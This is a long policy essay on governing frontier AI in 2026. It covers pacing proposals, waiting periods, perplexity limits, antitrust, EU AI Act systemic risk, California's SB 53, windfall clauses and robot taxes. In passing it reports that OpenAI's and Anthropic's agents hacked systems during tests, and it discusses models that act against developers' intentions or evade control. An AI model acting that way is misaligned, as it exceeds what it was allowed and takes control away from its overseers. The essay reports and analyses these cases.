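In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

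The clause specifies who should act and how, unlike many later proposals. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to building AGI, and it faces no penalty for deciding wrongly. In a close race, every company can also believe that the others should be helping it. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause.

The leading developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023. Each company lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests its models for them, and promises certain safeguards before it releases a model that has them. The frameworks are more specific than the Charter, but each company still writes its own thresholds, runs its own tests and can revise both. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One developer's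 careless release could therefore lower the standard at another.

### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies asked the US government for help in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed the hacking by its own agents. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the hacking had forced the company to pause training.

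MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes a letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter seeks the ability to slow down later and does not call for a slowdown now. It names no agency or deadline.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out three steps, each needing wider agreement than the last. The first is for a developer to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, which it can do on its own. The second is for developers in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and some of that coordination needs government support to be legal. The last is to try to coordinate with authoritarian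 governments.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once, and this has already exposed a problem. The testing organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. In the game above, a conditional promise depends on rivals seeing each other's actions, but here competition is a reason to hide them. Evaluators can partly get round this problem by reporting only whether a company has kept its promise.

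Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a federal law. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build better ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

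Congress could act on all of this, and the waiting period is specific enough to vote on. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how an auditor might check it. The developer files a hash of the model, a short fingerprint of its exact weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and may use that version only for safety testing until the period ends. The hash shows which model the company had and when, but not whether anyone used it early, so the auditor would also need access to the company's computer logs.

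The power to block models is much less definite. Lifland (2026) supports it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's objections

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with adequate safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as one of the yardsticks. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word fragment a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Developers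 would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's figures, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as "responding in kind". The exchange was a small success for reciprocity and required no regulator or contract.

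Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

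Developers could also easily game the limit by changing the training in ways that worsen the figure but leave the model just as capable. If a limit restricted only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

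Pachocki had already conceded that the measure ignores advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare across companies. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that a limit would be good but that other proposals are better. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Bank regulators likewise combine the credit gap with judgement, but that is easier for one regulator than for several competitors who must agree.

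### The superintelligence ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The bill is clear about who must stop, but its scope depends heavily on the list of precursors. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be easier to draft, but legislators would have to decide when using AI to write code becomes self-improvement. Companies have used it for years to write code for routine tasks such as filtering data.

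### Why Anthropic's delay buys so little time

While Congress considers these proposals, Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that it is very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

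The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulated the delay with its model of AI progress. In the simulations, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only 2 to 3 days later, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The forecasting model measures progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Each milestone, such as an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose its human programmers than the AI, requires a certain amount of effective compute. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to estimate that amount from how much AI already speeds up engineers' work. As AI improves, it helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce better AI sooner.

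Postponing a training run does little to interrupt this loop, because the research continues. For six weeks Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better algorithms with the models they already have, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. Suppose the new model would have made research 6 percent faster than the old one does. Anthropic would then lose about two and a half days of progress (42 × 0.06) by working without it for 42 extra days. The 6 percent is invented, but the example shows how postponing a run for weeks can set research back by only days.

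A waiting period does more to slow the race, because it applies to every new model and the losses add up. A cap on the computing power used to make models more capable does even more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use at most 15 percent of their computing power for this purpose and disclose how they use all of it, with an independent auditor checking the disclosures.

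| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |
| 15 percent cap from January 2027 | About a year for an intelligence explosion |

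Anthropic has promised to try the 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers that hopelessly inadequate. Even a 60-day wait would fall well short of Amodei's own goal. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a delay of only about four months.

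Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation. The model depends on how much AI speeds up research. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The order of the measures in the table is probably more reliable than the number of days.

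Unilateral restraint also leaves OpenAI and Google free to carry on. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Such copying is plausible when a practice is easy to adopt and helps with hiring. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that a company racing to stay in front also pushes its rivals to race harder towards superintelligence.

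There are also ways to get more safety research done without delaying AI development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can take computing power for safety from its customers or from capability research. In the model, taking it from customers early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research came within a percentage point of the same result. These figures depend on how fast safety research pays off, which nobody knows. Serving fewer customers would also cost a developer revenue that its rivals could pick up, so this remedy also has a collective-action problem.

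### Antitrust, regulatory capture and China

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. American law forbids agreements that restrain trade, so the plaintiffs must prove that the companies made one. Similar public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement.

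An actual agreement between AI companies would be harder to defend, even with good motives. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition was the danger. AI companies that privately agreed to delay their models would be making much the same argument.

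Companies run less antitrust risk if each slows down on its own, as Anthropic did, or if they lobby for a law, which the courts largely protect from antitrust claims. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. The Justice Department can already tell companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. That would be quicker than a new law, but only Congress could stop private plaintiffs such as these subscribers from suing.

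David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company with billions in revenue can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than a newcomer. But Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and to keep companies liable for harm even when they comply with the law. A company mainly seeking protection would probably ask for the opposite. Congress could reduce the worry by applying the rules only to the most capable models and having an agency set the threshold.

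Competition with China is the hardest obstacle to slowing down. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and he rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If China kept its pace, the four-month delay that Gould and Bostock found would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead, and a one-year delay would use up all of it.

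Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. The American models that Chinese developers could distil, by training their own models on the outputs, would be weaker, and the American work they could steal would be less advanced. This would probably offset part of the loss, but it would not slow Chinese companies' own research. Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei relies more on export controls to hold China back. The incident channel that the two governments have agreed to is useful to either approach, but it does not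 limit research.

### Which steps can be undone

By early December 2026 developers had taken only steps that they could take alone.

| Step | Who must act | Status | Do others have to follow? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | A developer | Begun at Anthropic | No | Withdraw their access |
| Six-week delay | A developer | Under way at Anthropic | For any real effect on the race | Start the run |
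| 14-day wait | A developer | Promised by Anthropic | For any real effect on the race | End the experiment |
| Shared capability limits | All leading developers | Proposed | Yes | Any one of them can leave |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Congress | Proposed | American rivals would have to, Chinese ones would not | Amend the law |
| Ban on superintelligence | Congress | Introduced as a bill | Yes, abroad as well | Repeal the law |

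The steps already taken are easy to undo, so they give rivals little reassurance. Publishing the loss figures is a partial exception, because competitors keep what they have learned even if the company later stops publishing. A legal waiting period would bind companies more firmly, and an agency could adjust it as evidence came in. Congress could start with the 14 days that Anthropic is about to try. To help Congress set the next waiting period, Anthropic would have to publish what its testers found in those two weeks and how much the wait slowed its researchers.

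## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". In banking, the term means the danger that one failure will spread through a connected system. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, points out that the Act uses it more broadly, to include a model's effects on society. But legislators tied the term to the model because they needed something a regulator could inspect.

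### The definition and the threshold

Under Article 3 of the Act, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

1. It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
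3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer through the businesses that build on its model to their customers.

"Society as a whole" could cover almost any structural harm. The first condition excludes many of these harms, because a harm does not qualify if older and weaker models could cause it just as easily.

Nobody can measure a model's impact before people use it, so the Act relies on the amount of computation used in training. In the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). A common rule of thumb estimates the total as

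6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10^25 and crosses it.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Carey counts about 25 models above the threshold in 2025, and objects that a smaller model could do great damage if built into critical infrastructure. The Commission can partly address this by designating smaller models with equivalent capabilities or impact. It can also change the threshold as training becomes more efficient, though it was still 10^25 in July 2026.

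### What developers have to do

Developers of these models have four main duties under Article 55. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and intrusion, and evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find faults. The fine for a breach can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict access to them.

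Article 55 does not specify which risks a developer must look for or how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies most of that detail. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. The Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, but a signatory that ignored the Code would find it hard to prove that it had complied with the Act.

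According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, every signatory must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

For each systemic risk, the company tests the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, the company must send the AI Office a report on this work before the model goes on sale. If a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the company has two days to report it.

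The Code of Practice is less strict about wider social risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories must also list other possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, including harm to democratic processes. Each company then judges whether any of these risks could come from its own model and count as systemic. If it reasonably concludes that none do, it has to do little more about them.

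The drafters changed how they classified some of these risks. Their first draft, in November 2024, had large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research on the main list. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration", and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected. The final version kept discrimination off the main list but made it mandatory to look for other risks. The introduction to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also told readers not to expect performance indicators in the final text, which left outsiders less to check.

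Carey thinks developers' influence over the details favours risks that engineers can quantify. That is plausible, but the Act's definition of systemic risk also favoured those risks, because it covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. Discrimination is often not specific to them, since a weak hiring program can discriminate as badly as a strong one.

### Who signed, and what the Commission has done

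By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that deals with systemic risk. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code went beyond the Act.

The duties took effect that month, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people for the work. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

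The hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents became the first real test of the Act's systemic risk rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission had not yet fined any developer over systemic risk.

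The case may depend on how two provisions fit together. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. If the exemption applies, the Act will not cover some of the clearest examples of the loss of control that it names. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, quotes Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post.

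### Where loss of human control drops out

People could lose control of AI suddenly, when a model evades its operators, or gradually, as managers and officials hand over one decision after another. The Act treats these two risks very differently. It opens with recitals, which explain the law but create no duties of their own. *Recital 110* lists examples of systemic risk, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

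| Stage | A model evades its operators | People gradually hand over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 110 | Named | Not named, though harm to democratic processes could cover part of it |
| Definition in Article 3 | Covered, since it depends on advanced capabilities | Covered only if the harm is specific to the most advanced models |
| Duty in Article 55 | The developer must assess and reduce it | The same duty, but only for what the definition covers |
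| Code of Practice | Every signatory must assess it | Each signatory decides whether it counts |
| Fine | Up to 3 percent of turnover | Very unlikely |

The Act's definition of systemic risk mostly excludes the gradual version. Some of it might still qualify, because only capable models can take over certain kinds of work. But to fine a developer for ignoring it, the Commission would have to show that the harm came from that developer's model, even though thousands of customers had made the decisions and many of them had used a rival's model.

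Recital 110 does not mention concentration of power, but the final Code gives it as an example of the other risks that a signatory should consider. A developer would then have to report that its own commercial success endangered society, which few boards are likely to do.

The Act deals with human oversight more directly in its separate rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand and override the results, and employers must assign that task to someone with the training and authority to do it. These duties now start in December 2027. Because they apply to one system at a time, they could stop an employer from having a reviewer approve results without checking them, but they could not stop a whole economy from delegating too much to AI.

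### California's narrower definition

SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks and incident reports, avoids the word "systemic". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
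- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Harm | Open-ended, including to society as a whole | Deaths, injuries or property damage in one incident |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce the risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
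| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

SB 53's full duty to publish a framework applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train would fall under the EU's presumption of systemic risk but not under SB 53.

California's definition is easier to apply because a court can count deaths and add up damage, but it excludes almost all structural harms. A billion dollars lost through a million small wrongful decisions would not come from a single incident, and a loss of political influence would not be property damage. The EU's definition at least gives the Commission a basis for arguing that a harm counts when it does not fit the list.

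### The case for narrowing, and the case against

A narrow definition of systemic risk helps the regulator by giving it a specific company to question. The AI Office knows who trained a model, can demand test results, and can fine the company for withholding them. If the law instead imposed a duty to prevent harm to society, without linking it to a particular product, every developer could say that someone else caused the harm.

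Carey sees a gap in the Act because its systemic-risk duties stop at the model, while harm appears only when somebody puts the model into a working product. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) confirms that the chapter applies to providers of models and "not AI systems", though it asks them to consider the likely products. But Carey also accepts that stricter duties for downstream businesses could overwhelm small firms and scatter risk management among companies that each see little of the risk.

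The case against narrowing is that components that each comply with the rules can cause harm together. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that risk-based rules treat risk as a property of a product, when much of it comes from how products, companies and rules affect one another. In the paper's main scenario, a regulator requires bias audits and human oversight for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit. Companies respond by splitting each decision among several components, such as a filter, a recommender and a human reviewer, so that each falls below the regulatory threshold. Each component passes its audit, but the reviewer sees only the candidates the filter lets through. Discrimination continues, and smaller competitors leave the market because they cannot afford the paperwork.

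The mechanism is believable, but the scenario is invented, and Paz writes that the pattern has appeared repeatedly without documenting a case. The EU's drafters anticipated part of this pattern, since the high-risk list includes programs that filter job applications. An employer could not escape the duties just by separating the filter from the final decision. Companies may well try to stretch the exemption for narrow preparatory tasks, but it does not apply to systems that profile people.

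Paz concludes that risk-based rules are "structurally incapable" of managing such harm, which goes too far. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) also treats AI as a complex system, yet its proposals include risk thresholds that would trigger intervention. Thresholds can be useful in a complex system if someone also watches for what they miss. Paz sensibly recommends that regulators map how actors interact, simulate rules before adopting them, and revise them as evidence comes in, but does not specify what regulators should measure or what result should make them act.

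### Delegation to models that all pass

Suppose 2,000 companies and public bodies in Europe use models from five developers to decide on benefit claims, suppliers and budgets. All five models have passed their assessments. At one benefits office, a caseworker reviews 40 recommendations a day, at 12 minutes each, and overturns the two (5 percent) that are wrong. Because the model is usually right, the manager raises the load to 400 a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. The caseworker still overturns only two a day, so if the model is wrong as often as before, 18 wrong decisions get through daily. Other offices copy the change because it saves money, and ten years later hardly anyone at these offices can decide a claim without the model.

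The AI Office could examine all five models and find nothing wrong, because none has escaped control and the developers did not set the caseworkers' workload. Public benefits are on the Act's high-risk list, so from December 2027 a national regulator could act against the benefits office, since 72 seconds may be too little time for real oversight. The list does not include choosing suppliers or setting budgets. Even where the Act applies, it regulates how each office uses its own system and does not require anyone to consider what happens when 2,000 organizations lose the same skills at the same time.

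Paz's approach is better at detecting the problem, because it looks at results across the whole system, but worse at stopping it. No company in the example has done anything that a court could easily call unlawful, and a regulator with only a map of the interactions would have no order to issue.

Widening the definition of systemic risk would not help much here, since developers' customers decide how carefully to check the results. Whoever can observe and regulate those customers is more likely to be able to address the problem. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, already asks businesses every year whether they use AI. The Commission, which sets the questions, could add one on how many decisions go through without a person checking them. This would cost little, and the question would be easy to drop if the answers proved useless.

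Businesses might overstate how much they check, so national regulators would need a second measure for high-risk uses. They could have offices plant known errors in the caseworkers' queue, with safeguards so that no real claimant lost money. If caseworkers caught 80 of 100 planted errors one year and 30 three years later, the regulator would have evidence that oversight had become nominal, and could order the office to cut their workload. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, but only within the areas the Act already covers. Extending these checks to suppliers and budgets would probably take a new law.

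## Sharing AI profits: the windfall clause, robot taxes and public funds

If a benefits office replaces caseworkers with AI, they lose their wages even if the office oversees the AI carefully. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, expect robots that learn and act in the physical world to displace workers and raise returns for the robots' owners. Office software could do the same, and income would shift from workers to the owners of AI even if every employer was just choosing the cheaper option. The most direct remedy is to move some of the money back. AI companies could promise in advance to give profits away, governments could tax automation, or the public could own part of the companies.

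### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI firms sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if these ever become extreme. The thresholds are set by comparing a firm's pre-tax profit with the world's annual economic output, so they rise as the economy grows. The paper's schedule, offered only as an illustration, works like income tax brackets.

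| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes:

- nothing on the first $268 billion
- 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion
- 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion.

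The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of the profit.

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their paper, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm with profits above 0.1 percent of world output. World output is now about $120 trillion, so the threshold is roughly $120 billion. Alphabet earned more than that in 2025, but it would owe only 1 percent of the excess, a few hundred million dollars.

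The schedule raises large sums only if one firm becomes enormous. If ten firms each earn 0.9 percent of world output, their donations add up to 0.08 percent of world output. A single firm earning the same 9 percent total would owe 1.6 percent, twenty times as much. If most of the gains go to the thousands of businesses that use AI to cut their wage bills, the clause will raise almost nothing, even though income will have shifted from labour to owners as the diagnosis predicts.

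A government could reach those gains with ordinary taxes. In *The Windfall Clause*, an earlier version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) accept that taxation might be better overall. But they argue that a clause needs the consent of individual firms rather than a political majority, and that it could send money to poor countries, which most taxes do not.

### Cheap to give, cheap to break

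No leading AI developer has publicly signed a windfall clause, although signing early should cost very little. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm with a 1 percent chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and then owing $488 billion every year forever. They discount at 10 percent a year by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay, which gives an expected cost in 2019 of $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave away in 2015. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion. In return, the firm might recruit researchers more easily and face less risk of expropriation.

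O'Keefe and colleagues warned that "the clock is ticking" because the promise becomes more expensive as the profits get closer. With a 10 percent chance of a windfall starting in ten years, the same calculation puts the promise's cost at about $170 billion.

But companies may break profit-sharing promises as easily as they make them. The closest thing to a test so far is the profit cap that OpenAI adopted in 2019. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. By 2025 OpenAI needed far more capital. The Japanese investor SoftBank reserved the right to reduce its planned investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. In October OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. It was still losing money, so the cap had not yet redirected any profits.

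The nonprofit did get something in return for this broken promise. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change, it ended up with about 26 percent of the company and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The nonprofit will probably do better than it would have under the cap if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but it will get much less in the extreme case for which OpenAI designed the cap.

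Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, are more hopeful about such promises. In their model of competing developers, firms gain from joining a clause in a wide range of situations, join more often when the competition is more dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw even after learning one another's capabilities. They also say that firms must find the commitment credible. That is harder now that OpenAI has given up its profit cap, mainly because of investors, who can instead choose a company that will not give profits away.

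*The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms* discusses one response, which is to give the charitable beneficiaries shares or convertible bonds instead of cash. The firm could then sell preferred shares to new investors, which would solve the funding problem partly by giving those investors a stronger claim on the windfall than the beneficiaries have.

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* makes a different objection, that the clause would mainly benefit the firms' managers and concentrate power in their hands. The worry has some basis, because O'Keefe and colleagues suggest attracting signatories by letting firms influence how the money is spent. Giving the money to an independent recipient would reduce the problem, but might make firms less willing to sign.

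### Taxing robots

An American employer who pays a clerk $50,000 also pays $3,825 in payroll tax, and the clerk pays the same amount plus income tax. If software replaces the clerk, the government no longer collects these taxes, though some of the employer's saving may become taxable profit. A robot tax would recover part of the lost revenue and make employers slower to replace people.

The European Parliament considered taxing robots in 2017. A draft report by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, suggested that companies might have to disclose how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could tax that contribution. Parliament rejected that part in February and passed the rest of the resolution by 396 votes to 123. Opponents feared that a tax would hurt European competitiveness. Even if Parliament had backed the tax, it could only have requested it, because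 the Commission proposes EU laws and every member state has to agree to an EU tax.

The same year, South Korea trimmed a subsidy for automation, a change often called the world's first robot tax although it introduced no new tax. Companies that bought automation equipment could deduct 3 to 7 percent of the cost from their tax bill, depending on their size, and the government moved to reduce those rates by up to 2 percentage points. On a $1 million machine, that is at most $20,000. South Korean factories went from about 630 robots per 10,000 workers in 2016 to more than 1,000 in 2023, the highest figure in the world. They might have bought even more with the full credit, but a 2 percent change in price was unlikely to have much effect.

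South Korea avoided the hardest part of a robot tax, defining a robot, because it cut an existing tax credit and the tax office already had a list of qualifying equipment. A new tax would need a definition that covers a welding arm and perhaps a self-checkout till, but presumably not spreadsheet software. If the tax is a fixed sum per machine, manufacturers will build one large robot instead of two small ones. If it depends on how many workers a company has replaced, an older company pays for every clerk it lets go, while a new competitor that never employed anyone pays nothing.

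AI software makes the definition even harder, because the same model may replace a call centre and help a doctor read scans. Governments could tax computing power or tokens, which are at least countable. But the tax would then be the same on a million tokens used for tutoring as on a million used to replace clerks, and companies could move the computing abroad.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), who assess taxes on robots, compute and tokens, find that taxes on consumption may become the main source of revenue if AI displaces labour. A sales tax avoids the definition problem and is hard to escape by moving a data centre, since it applies where people buy things. By itself it falls heavily on the poor, who spend most of what they have, so a government would need to return much of the revenue to them. Korinek and Lockwood also expect it to become inadequate if autonomous AI systems eventually absorb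 a growing share of resources, because people would then account for a smaller share of consumption.

The idea of a robot tax has returned. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a paper of April 2026, suggested higher taxes on capital and "taxes related to automated labor". The latter phrase does not define what would be taxed precisely enough for a finance ministry to collect it.

### Public funds and payments to citizens

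The most specific proposal for a public fund is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders. It would require every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to make a one-time transfer of half its shares to a national fund within 90 days. According to *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could pay out 5 percent a year. That is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American.

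The fund's payments to Americans are less certain than its shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so payments would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. If the companies paid out 1 percent of their value, which is more than many large technology firms do now, each American would get about $200. The fund could use its votes to demand higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest.

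Those votes could matter more than the cheques. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would control half of every large American AI company and could slow all of them at once. The plan would also give those seven people great power over the economy. David Sacks called it a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

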